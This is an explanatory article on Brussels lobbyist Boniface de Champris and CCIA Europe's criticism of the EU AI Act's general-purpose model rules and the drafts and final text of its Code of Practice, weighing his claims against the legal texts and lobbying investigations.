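# Boniface de Champris and the Tech Industry's Case Against the EU AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code

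## Who Boniface de Champris is, and his criticism of the 2023 AI Act deal

Boniface de Champris is a lobbyist in Brussels. He leads work on artificial intelligence at CCIA Europe, the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association of mostly large American technology companies. Since 2023 he has regularly criticised the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He has mainly criticised its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. Several CCIA members make such models, so the rules apply to companies he represents.

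De Champris joined CCIA Europe in 2023. According to his staff biography, CCIA's *Boniface de Champris*, he had worked as a public affairs consultant on French and European digital policy and had also been a trainee in the European Commission's legal service. He has degrees in French and German law and an executive master's in law and artificial intelligence. He was Policy Manager when PYMNTS, a business news site, published the notice of his hiring, Senior Policy Manager by February 2024, and AI Policy Lead by 2026.

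CCIA, the association he represents, was founded in 1972 and has its main office in Washington. It describes itself as a not-for-profit that speaks for "a broad cross section of communications and technology firms". CCIA Europe says it started in Brussels in 2009. Members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by the Dutch research group SOMO. The news service Agence Europe describes the membership as mainly American in *CCIA urges future Danish Presidency of EU Council*. Some members are not AI model developers, such as Airbnb, whose membership CCIA Europe (2026) announced in March 2026.

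The association's spending on EU lobbying is harder to establish. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, which uses the budgets lobbyists declare in the EU Transparency Register, lists €400,000 to €499,999 and four full-time lobbyists for 2018, well before the AI Act. CCIA's largest members spend far more in their own names. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German transparency group LobbyControl, gives declared annual budgets of more than €10 million for Meta, €9 million for Amazon and €8 million for Apple. LobbyControl also warns that the register is full of inaccurate data, so all these numbers are rough.

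### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original design sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring or emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, but places strict duties on the companies responsible. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to be open about the use of AI. The great majority of systems are in the fourth level and pose little or no risk.

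A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme well, because nobody can say in advance which risk level its uses will fall into. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for such models. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their models pose systemic risk.

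"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The level of this compute threshold was later disputed. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Under Article 55, providers above the threshold must also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

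The Act gives little detail on those duties and leaves the rest to a code of practice. Article 56 requires the AI Office, a department of the Commission, to encourage and help the drafting of one. Following the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties either way. Until European technical standards exist, a provider that follows the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A provider that stays out has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing therefore offers a more predictable way to comply, but any provider that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

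### How foundation models entered the negotiations

The 2021 proposal had no such chapter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council of member states, which both had to agree on the law, were still working out their positions. At the time, most people in the debate spoke of "foundation models", a term from a Stanford University paper for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks.

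*Byte by byte* (November 2023) is the most detailed account of the positions at the time, though it is hostile to the industry and its publisher, Corporate Europe Observatory, campaigns against corporate lobbying. In late 2022 the Council proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and left the difficult questions to the Commission. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work, went further and proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". By June the Parliament had settled on narrower rules. Providers of foundation models would have to show the authorities how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers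 of generative models would also have to disclose that content was machine-generated and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then met in trilogues, the closed negotiations that settle the text of an EU law. In October they were considering tiered rules, with outside auditors checking the most capable models. On 10 November the talks broke down. Germany, France and Italy refused stricter rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Bareis, 2023). In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, blamed pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the German and French start-ups that the governments hoped would rival OpenAI. Bareis also asked how a rule could be mandatory without any sanction.

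Another meeting on 27 November ended without progress. Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* that the three governments wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, with no European sanctions at first. The Parliament's negotiators could accept a code only on top of basic legal obligations, and they wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. By 30 November the Commission had proposed a compromise, according to the German AI Association (2023), which represents AI companies in Germany.

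The negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December. On foundation models, it was much closer to the Parliament's position than to that of the German, French and Italian governments. It imposed some duties on every provider and more on providers of models with systemic risk, and it provided for an AI Office to enforce them. The three governments had wanted a code to replace legal duties, but the deal made it a way for providers to show compliance with them.

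### The statement of 9 December 2023

CCIA Europe published its response, *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), the next day. Most of the text has no named author. CCIA Europe welcomed several improvements, including letting developers show that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk. But it objected that the deal "largely departs" from the Commission's risk-based approach. It also said the deal puts stringent obligations on developers of the technologies "that underpin many downstream systems", which will probably slow innovation. Its third complaint was that the deal imposes strict requirements on some low-risk systems and bans others, which "could lead to an exodus of European AI companies and talent".

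The exodus warning concerns the Act's rules on uses of AI, not its rules on models. In the statement, it follows the sentence on low-risk systems and bans, which both belong to the part of the Act that classifies uses.

Daniel Friedlaender, the head of the office, said that speed had prevailed over quality, with "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy". De Champris said that the Act lacked the vision and ambition of European start-ups and businesses, and that it might "end up chasing away the European champions" that the EU wants so badly to empower.

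Neither the statement nor the two quotations include a figure or name a company that was thinking of leaving. DigitalEurope, another trade association, had warned in November that the rules could force new AI companies out of Europe, and estimated that compliance would cost a start-up well over €300,000, according to Finextra, a financial technology news site.

Europeans were making the same case for European champions as the association, whose members are mainly American companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, had written that the Parliament's provisions would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging, and more than 150 business executives had signed an open letter making a similar argument. Mistral had about eighteen people at the time, and a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a company of that size than for Google.

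The heaviest duties on models did not fall on companies of that size, which weakens de Champris's point. The Future Society, a think tank, had estimated that about ten providers would land in the top tier under discussion in October, and Corporate Europe Observatory lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among them. Three of those five are CCIA members or have been named as such. A European start-up below the threshold would have to write documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, but would be exempt from some of these duties if it released its model openly. That is a real burden, but it seems a weak reason to emigrate, particularly as the Act also covers foreign providers that sell their models in the EU. His remark is more plausible as a complaint about the whole law, including the high-risk rules that a start-up selling hiring or medical software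 would face, than about the rules for models.

### Regulating uses or regulating technology

The charge that the deal "departs" from the risk-based approach rested on an argument that CCIA Europe had been making all autumn. De Champris's name is not on any of the three main texts, which are CCIA Europe's unsigned September explainer, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a 19 October letter to the negotiators signed by Friedlaender, and a 27 November joint statement by six technology associations.

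The argument is that companies build foundation models into many different applications, and the harm a model can do depends on the application. The same model can translate a press release or rank job applicants. Only the ranking can lose somebody a job, and the Act already treats recruitment as a high-risk use. By this reasoning, a rule that applies to the model itself burdens every harmless use in order to reach the few dangerous ones. The six associations, in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), wanted the law to regulate uses of AI in proportion to their risk, whatever the underlying technology. Google compared the proposed tier for advanced models to examining how a manufacturer builds a car when one could run a crash test. The September explainer also cites a paper on regulating ChatGPT and similar models, which argues that the EU should concentrate on high-risk applications.

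Friedlaender's letter, CCIA Europe's *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), also argues against singling out the largest models. It says there is no evidence that risk rises with the size of the provider, and that smaller models can have as much impact as larger ones. It also says a limit based on computing power would be a "glass ceiling" for European companies that wanted to grow. Friedlaender also pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has extra rules for the very largest. Legislators had debated where to draw that line for 18 months, while the AI negotiators had only weeks, and some governments still found that the extra rules didn't cover services they considered risky.

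These two arguments are in tension. If a small model can do as much damage as a large one, a threshold leaves out dangerous models, and the natural remedy is to cover more models. CCIA Europe drew the opposite conclusion because it thought rules on uses would address the danger whichever model it came from, so its case depends on whether they would.

Bareis thought not, because faults in a model, whether security gaps, poor performance or discriminatory biases, spread into the applications that other companies build on it. For example, a small company that sells a recruitment tool might rent its model from a large developer, sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back. The company can test the answers, add instructions and filter the results, but it usually cannot see the training data or retrain the model. If the model marks down women's CVs, the company may be able to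 work around the problem, but the fault remains in the model, and every other company that rents it must find a workaround too. Bareis argued that the proposal by Germany, France and Italy would in this way shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller businesses.

The six industry associations partly conceded this when they asked for a formal mechanism for model providers to tell the companies using their models about "model capabilities and limitations". They would hardly have needed one if those companies could find out everything themselves. Information only partly solves the problem, however, because a company that knows about a fault may still be unable to repair it.

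Google's car analogy has a related weakness, because a model that a company sells is itself a product. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on powerful AI, called it "unconvincing" to argue that no other product faces regulation at the level of the model. It noted that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. In *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the International Bar Association reports another comparison, in which such a model is something like a wholesale component in telecommunications.

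A law that regulates AI only by use is also poorly suited to cases where people misuse a model directly. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack is not operating a high-risk system in recruitment or education, so there is no intermediary business on which to place a duty. Only the developer can make the model less helpful to attackers. The Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3, covers harm "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which is close to Bareis's point.

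CCIA Europe's objection to the criterion was stronger. Training compute measures how much arithmetic went into a model, which is at best an indirect sign of how dangerous the model is. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, still defended a special category for systemic models, arguing that their developers tend to be large enough to afford compliance and that a lapse by a small company with few customers tends to do much less damage. These arguments don't require an exact threshold, but they do require someone to keep it up to date, which is presumably why the Act lets the Commission change it.

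### The lobbying charge and the final text

Corporate Europe Observatory, in sharp contrast to CCIA Europe, argued that technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping necessary requirements off foundation models. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. In the Parliament, 185 of 277 declared meetings were with industry. According to minutes from March 2023, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

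This is good evidence that the companies had access and that their argument closely matched CCIA Europe's, but weaker evidence that they influenced the outcome. The Parliament did narrow its plans after the busiest month of lobbying, but members such as Voss had their own objections, and the French government wanted a national AI industry regardless of Google's views. The group's report also predates the deal and describes foundation models as still "under heated political discussion", so its verdict was at most provisional.

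The final text does not support the claim as stated. It imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models regardless of what their customers do with the model, which CCIA Europe had opposed. It includes a compute threshold, despite the October letter, and copyright duties, which CCIA Europe, Google, Microsoft and Meta had all resisted. The negotiators also kept the tier for advanced models, which Google had wanted them to reject altogether.

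The industry failed to prevent the regulation of models, but it got a good part of what it wanted on how they are regulated. Microsoft had asked for the removal of "references to independent experts", and Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but not to bring in outside evaluators, although external assessment came up again when the Code was drafted. Microsoft had also wanted to exempt models that are not on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release. Article 53 contains the mechanism for passing information downstream that the six associations had requested. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused each change, but the outcome doesn't fit either account very well.

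CCIA Europe's complaint that the deal departed from the risk-based approach needs a similar correction. The negotiators kept the four levels of risk and added a second set of rules alongside them. The stricter half of that set also depends on risk, but on the risk of the model rather than of a particular use.

By the time diplomats from the member states endorsed the final wording in February 2024, de Champris's tone had changed. In a statement from CCIA Europe, he called the endorsement "an important step". He still complained that negotiators had declared victory too early in December, and that many of the rules "remain unclear" and could slow the arrival of new AI applications. But he said nothing more about champions leaving. He said the priority was now "proper implementation" and offered the association's help to the new AI Office. His complaint about clarity was fair for general-purpose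 models. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how, and the Act gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code ready that would provide it.

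## The drafts of the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and, in September 2024, appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests.

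The experts led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright for providers of general-purpose models in general. The other three dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, only for models that pose systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants discussed the drafts in the working groups and could comment in writing.

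The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The third followed on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### De Champris on the three drafts

De Champris was fairly hopeful at first. On 16 October 2024, CCIA Europe held a roundtable on the Code with AI companies, officials, academics and civil society groups. He said seven months remained to deliver a Code that "provides the legal certainty needed for developers to continue innovating in Europe", according to CCIA's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024). A few days after the first draft, CCIA's *EU AI Act Implementation* (2024) presented a video interview in which he also asked for a flexible and proportionate approach. He described the drafting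 as a unique opportunity for stakeholders to help shape the rules.

It is hard to write a code that gives providers both legal certainty and flexibility. A provider has legal certainty if it can tell in advance whether it complies. That usually takes detailed rules, which leave less room for judgement. Some of the length that companies later complained about came from requests, including their own, for the drafters to define their terms.

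By 19 December he was much more critical. In CCIA's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), published the same day as the second draft, he said that the Code would "jeopardise the trade secrets and confidential information of companies" and contained measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". He found it "perplexing" that the second draft fell short of the first in critical areas, and warned that developers might not sign. In the unsigned part of the statement, CCIA also complained that the drafters had revived ideas lawmakers had rejected and that stakeholders had too little time to comment.

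In March he told Euronews reporter Cynthia Kroet that the third draft "makes limited progress from its highly problematic predecessor". He said in her article, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, that serious problems remained, including copyright and transparency obligations that threatened trade secrets, and "burdensome external risk assessments".

### Did the drafters revive a rejected idea?

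In an external assessment, people independent of the company evaluate a model's risks. In December CCIA Europe said that the Parliament and the Council had "explicitly rejected" this measure, along with different treatment for smaller and larger developers. Yann Padova, a lawyer who spoke at the October roundtable, had already objected that the Act never required third-party audits.

Padova was right about the Act. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not require providers to bring in anyone from outside. The negotiators had considered outside auditors in October 2023, so it is also fair to say that they dropped such a requirement. They still allowed external testing. Under *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's website, providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

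Recitals help interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own, so the dispute was about how much detail a code could add to this one. Companies argued that the provider may choose between internal and external testing. The chairs thought that external testing was appropriate in some cases and that the Code could specify which. The word "or" favours the companies, but "as appropriate" suggests that the choice depends on the circumstances, not just the provider's preference. A code meant to fill in Article 55 is a natural place to specify those circumstances.

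How persuasive this is depends on the draft. The first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Under the narrower second draft, a signatory, meaning a provider that commits to the Code, would need outside assessors before release only for risks where it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

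The chairs said they set these limits in response to providers, some of whom feared that external assessment would become a system of official approval before release. The second draft was easier on companies than the first on this point, which fits poorly with the claim that the text had got worse.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was stricter. It would have required outside assessors to examine every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the model was derived from a safe one or was "similarly safe" to a model already on the market. To count as similarly safe, a model could not score higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark or have new capabilities.

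Suppose a company releases a new flagship model that is much better at finding security flaws in software. Under the second draft, the company would need outsiders to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but could assess the other risks itself if it had evidence that they had not increased. Under the third draft, the model's higher scores would disqualify it from the exemption from outside assessment, and outsiders would have to assess every systemic risk on the company's list. A smaller and cheaper version of an existing model could still qualify. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the third draft weaker overall but welcomed the stricter exemption because providers would find it harder to exempt themselves.

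The companies did get some concessions. The requirement would start only on 2 November 2025, because many stakeholders thought there were too few competent assessors. A provider that found no qualified assessor could still go ahead, but would have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

"Mandatory" was therefore too strong for the second draft but more accurate for the third, at least for the most advanced models. The second draft is fairly easy to defend under Recital 114, because a company without the necessary expertise has an obvious need for outside help. The third is harder to defend because it made external assessment the normal route for every significant advance, while the recital lists internal testing first, without ranking the two.

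Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission may approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. A company that expected this had reason to worry about measures that went beyond the Act, even if it never meant to sign the Code. The usual reply, that signing is voluntary and a company can comply in another way, is a good one but doesn't fully answer this concern.

### Trade secrets and the security of models

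De Champris did not say in December which duties would expose trade secrets. The most likely ones in the second draft are the duties to document a model, publish safety reports, and give outside assessors access.

The drafters listed the required documentation in a long table that specified who would receive each item. Only the AI Office and national authorities could see the most sensitive items, and only on request. These included the design of the training process, the share of data from each type of source, and the computing power used. Companies building on the model would receive less, such as a general description of its architecture, how the provider had acquired its data, and the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns during training. Some developers keep that number secret, but the Act's annexes already require them to disclose it, so objecting to its disclosure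 is partly an objection to the Act. The drafters added details beyond the Act's requirements, such as how many parameters are active when the model produces an answer.

In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) write that under the Act, "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality". The European Commission's *Article 53* makes the duty to inform companies that build on a model subject to the protection of trade secrets. The main safeguard for information held by the authorities is *Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it.

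These protections are substantial but have limits. Article 78 allows for the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which cover the exposure of wrongdoing, and lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A legal duty of confidentiality also cannot guarantee that nobody will break into the AI Office's files. Still, the claim that documentation as such would "jeopardise" trade secrets needs an argument for why these rules would fail, and de Champris did not offer one.

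His case is stronger on publication. The second draft committed signatories to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each model, or similar documents. They could remove commercially sensitive information only if publishing it would do harm "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company might therefore have had to publish a trade secret if the public benefit was large enough, and Article 78 does not protect information that a company has published itself. The third draft narrowed this commitment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers would have to publish such documents only where necessary to assess and mitigate risks.

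Access for outside assessors was also a reasonable concern. Article 78 binds the authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation", a phrase that does not clearly include a private laboratory hired by a developer to test a model. The second draft required assessors to have information security protocols. The third explicitly allowed providers to refuse any assessor who would not agree to protect confidential information, even if that left them with no assessor.

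A detailed public account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. The second draft let signatories remove information whose publication would substantially increase systemic risk. Its protections were weaker for research after release, when providers of closed models would have to give outside assessors "secure and non-restrictive access". The chairs later clarified that it would be enough to provide access through an API, an interface that lets researchers' software send requests to a model but not copy it.

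The third draft introduced a different risk, however, because it called for providers to give selected researchers access to versions without some of the usual safeguards. Such versions are useful for testing what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but they are also more dangerous if misused, and the chairs allowed stricter conditions for access to them. De Champris's warning about security arguably fits this provision better than anything in the text he was criticising, but he mentioned only trade secrets in his comments to Euronews.

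The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in three of the working groups, made the opposite complaint: that the third draft's transparency rules would require providers to disclose only "contact details" to the public. That is accurate for the section on documentation, in which the drafters only encouraged providers to publish more, but the rules on systemic risk would still have required signatories with the most capable models to publish some safety information.

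### The time for comments

CCIA Europe said in December that stakeholders had "only 10 days" to review the first draft. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* (2024), the draft came out on Thursday 14 November and participants had until 28 November to comment. This gave them fourteen days, ten of them working days.

The association also doubted that anyone could have reviewed hundreds of responses "within two weeks". The chairs had three weeks, from 28 November to 19 December, to deal with 354 submissions and produce a new draft.

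The process was rushed, though less than both numbers suggest. The chairs acknowledged this in the second draft, citing the "short timeframe" and warning that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. Participants then had nearly four weeks, including Christmas and New Year, for the second draft and nineteen days for the third. The pressure came largely from the Act, which required a finished code by 2 May 2025.

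Short deadlines are also harder on small organisations than on Google or Microsoft, which can assign several lawyers to a draft. Civil society groups often had one or two people following the whole process. The European Writers Council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". Some participants had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. These accounts come from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in April 2025.

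### Who had access to the drafters

The investigation's main finding was that the companies had far better access to the chairs than anyone else. The chairs held separate workshops for model providers. About half of the companies reportedly invited were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon. Some 350 other organisations could not attend. In the working group meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where other participants could upvote them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when participants heard that only minor changes were still possible.

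The industry, however, thought providers were underrepresented. CCIA Europe had complained in October that providers made up only 5% of participants, although the Act says that they should "participate" in drafting while others "may support" it. Google told the Commission in January that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. The Act does distinguish these roles, but in the wording that the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reproduces, the AI Office "may invite" providers to participate. This does not guarantee providers any share of the seats. Providers could also still have privileged access as a small share of the participants, because a company in a workshop with the chairs does not need to win a vote on Slido to be heard.

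The Commission denied the charge. In Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's plans. It had announced special workshops for providers from the start, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions one on 23 October 2024. In March 2025 the Commission offered providers more of them in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, while the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

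Separate meetings with providers are not improper in themselves, since providers would have to apply the Code and know things about their models that nobody else does. It would have helped if others could follow what the providers said. The European Commission had promised all participants high-level minutes of the first workshop, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops.

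The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office, a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. All three had ties to large technology companies. Wavestone, for example, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This could matter if they left out inconvenient comments, but the investigation gives no example of that. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

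### Complaints that the third draft was too weak

Many other participants thought the companies were winning. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents news publishers, told Euronews that the third draft raised the question of "whether no code is better than this code", mainly because of its softer copyright measures. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe objected that providers would still be free to ignore the most serious risks to fundamental rights.

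Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act made a similar complaint. In a letter to Virkkunen on 25 March 2025, published by Fortune, current and former members of the European Parliament objected to changes in the code's list of systemic risks. The first two drafts had listed large-scale discrimination and threats to democracy among the risks that providers must assess. The threats to democracy included large-scale disinformation in the first draft and election manipulation in the second. The third draft moved both discrimination and threats to democracy to a list of risks "for potential consideration". The lawmakers called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the Act in this way through a code. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, was the first to sign.

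CCIA Europe had made almost the same argument in December, when it warned that the Code could become an "undemocratic vehicle" for overturning what lawmakers had agreed. More of the Act's text supported the lawmakers. Its definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, although the recital mentions external assessment only as one of two options. The definition also requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably is not, since much simpler systems discriminate too. That may justify leaving out some cases of discrimination, but it is a poor reason to make the whole category optional. Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, responded positively to the letter and said that the drafters would take up the discussion before the final version.

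This change is also the best evidence that lobbying affected the text. Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale discrimination to become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. This suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source. It doesn't show that the chairs made the change because of the companies' requests, or that the workshops mattered more than the written comments that anyone in the process could submit. The chairs were also under political pressure, including objections from the US government and the Commission's promises to reduce burdens on business.

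In some places the drafters said they had changed the text at the companies' request. In notes to the second draft, they explained that they let providers remove more information from published model reports because providers had objected to publishing them in full. Any consultation is supposed to allow this kind of influence. The companies had the same workshops and lobbied hard against external assessment, but the third draft still extended it to more risks.

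Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in a June opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, so both were well placed to hear about this, but they gave no source. If they were right, the companies could argue over the final wording when other participants had not seen a draft since March.

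## The final Code and who signed it

The AI Office published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and just over three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. It has three chapters, which providers can sign separately. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, all providers of general-purpose models can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to show that they meet Article 53. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

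The transparency chapter centers on a standard form for documenting a model. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that authorities must request the information meant for them and state their legal basis. The copyright chapter commits signatories to a written copyright policy and to limits on the web crawlers that collect pages for training. For example, crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must skip known piracy sites.

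The safety and security chapter is much longer. Signatories write a framework that explains how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and when they expect their models to become more dangerous. They then assess each model and report to the AI Office. The risks they assess always include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

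### De Champris's response

De Champris said in a CCIA Europe statement the same day that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". He accepted that the safety measures had become clearer but called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", giving external evaluations as his example. He also said the copyright section had "worsened".

The best-supported complaint in his statement was that the AI Office had not yet published its guidelines on how the rules apply. He also said companies needed more time. The Commission published the guidelines eight days later, on 18 July. They settled basic questions, such as how much training computation normally makes a model "general-purpose" and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The template for the public summary of training content followed on 24 July. Some companies therefore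 had about two weeks to find out whether the law covered them, and every provider had nine days with the template.

Trade secrets, his first objection in December, had disappeared from it. The drafters had made concessions on this point. The final chapter requires signatories to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information, and they no longer have to weigh the harm of publication against its benefit to society, as the second draft would have required. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, welcomed the Code's "protections of trade secrets", according to Stieffatre in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*.

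### Does the copyright chapter go beyond the Act?

De Champris named three copyright measures that he considered outside the Act's remit: complaint handling, requirements for search engines, and "vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms".

Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy, in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under the 2019 Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. The directive lets companies copy, for computer analysis, works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out.

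Signatories agree to name a contact point and to let rightsholders complain electronically about breaches of the copyright commitments. They must handle a properly substantiated complaint diligently and within a reasonable time, but can disregard one that is manifestly unfounded. De Champris was right that the Act does not require a complaints process, since Article 53 contains nothing about complaints, but he was wrong to list it among the new measures, because the third draft already had one. The process seems a modest burden for a large company, and a newspaper that suspects a crawler of ignoring its opt-out has few other ways to raise the matter besides going to court.

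The measure on search engines concerns publishers that want to keep their articles out of AI training but still appear in search results. If the same company runs both the search engine and the model, a publisher may fear that opting out of training will hurt its place in search results. Article 53 doesn't mention search rankings either, and this measure is the furthest from its wording, since a provider could respect every opt-out and still demote the sites that opted out. But the Code only encourages signatories to prevent this, so de Champris's phrase "specific requirements" is wrong here, although Google, a CCIA member with a dominant search engine, had an obvious interest in the measure.

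His third objection is harder to judge. Most publishers who want to opt out use robots.txt, a file on a website that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Code commits signatories to follow it, along with other machine-readable methods, such as metadata attached to an image, if a standards body has adopted them or if they are widely used and generally agreed after discussions at EU level. The underlying duty comes from Article 53 of the Act, which is not limited to robots.txt. The Act does not specify who decides which methods count, and the Code relies on a process that had not yet started. The Commission opened a consultation on the methods only in December 2025, four months after the duty had begun to apply. De Champris was therefore right that the process was vague, but the drafters could hardly have left the subject out.

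None of the three measures is forbidden. Under Article 56, a code should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which leaves room for additions that companies are free to refuse. "Outside the Act's remit" is accurate in the sense that Article 53 does not require a complaints channel, but the drafters still had the power to propose one.

### External assessment in the final text

The final Code kept external assessment as the normal rule for the most advanced models. In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that already counts as safe, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether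 the risk is acceptable.

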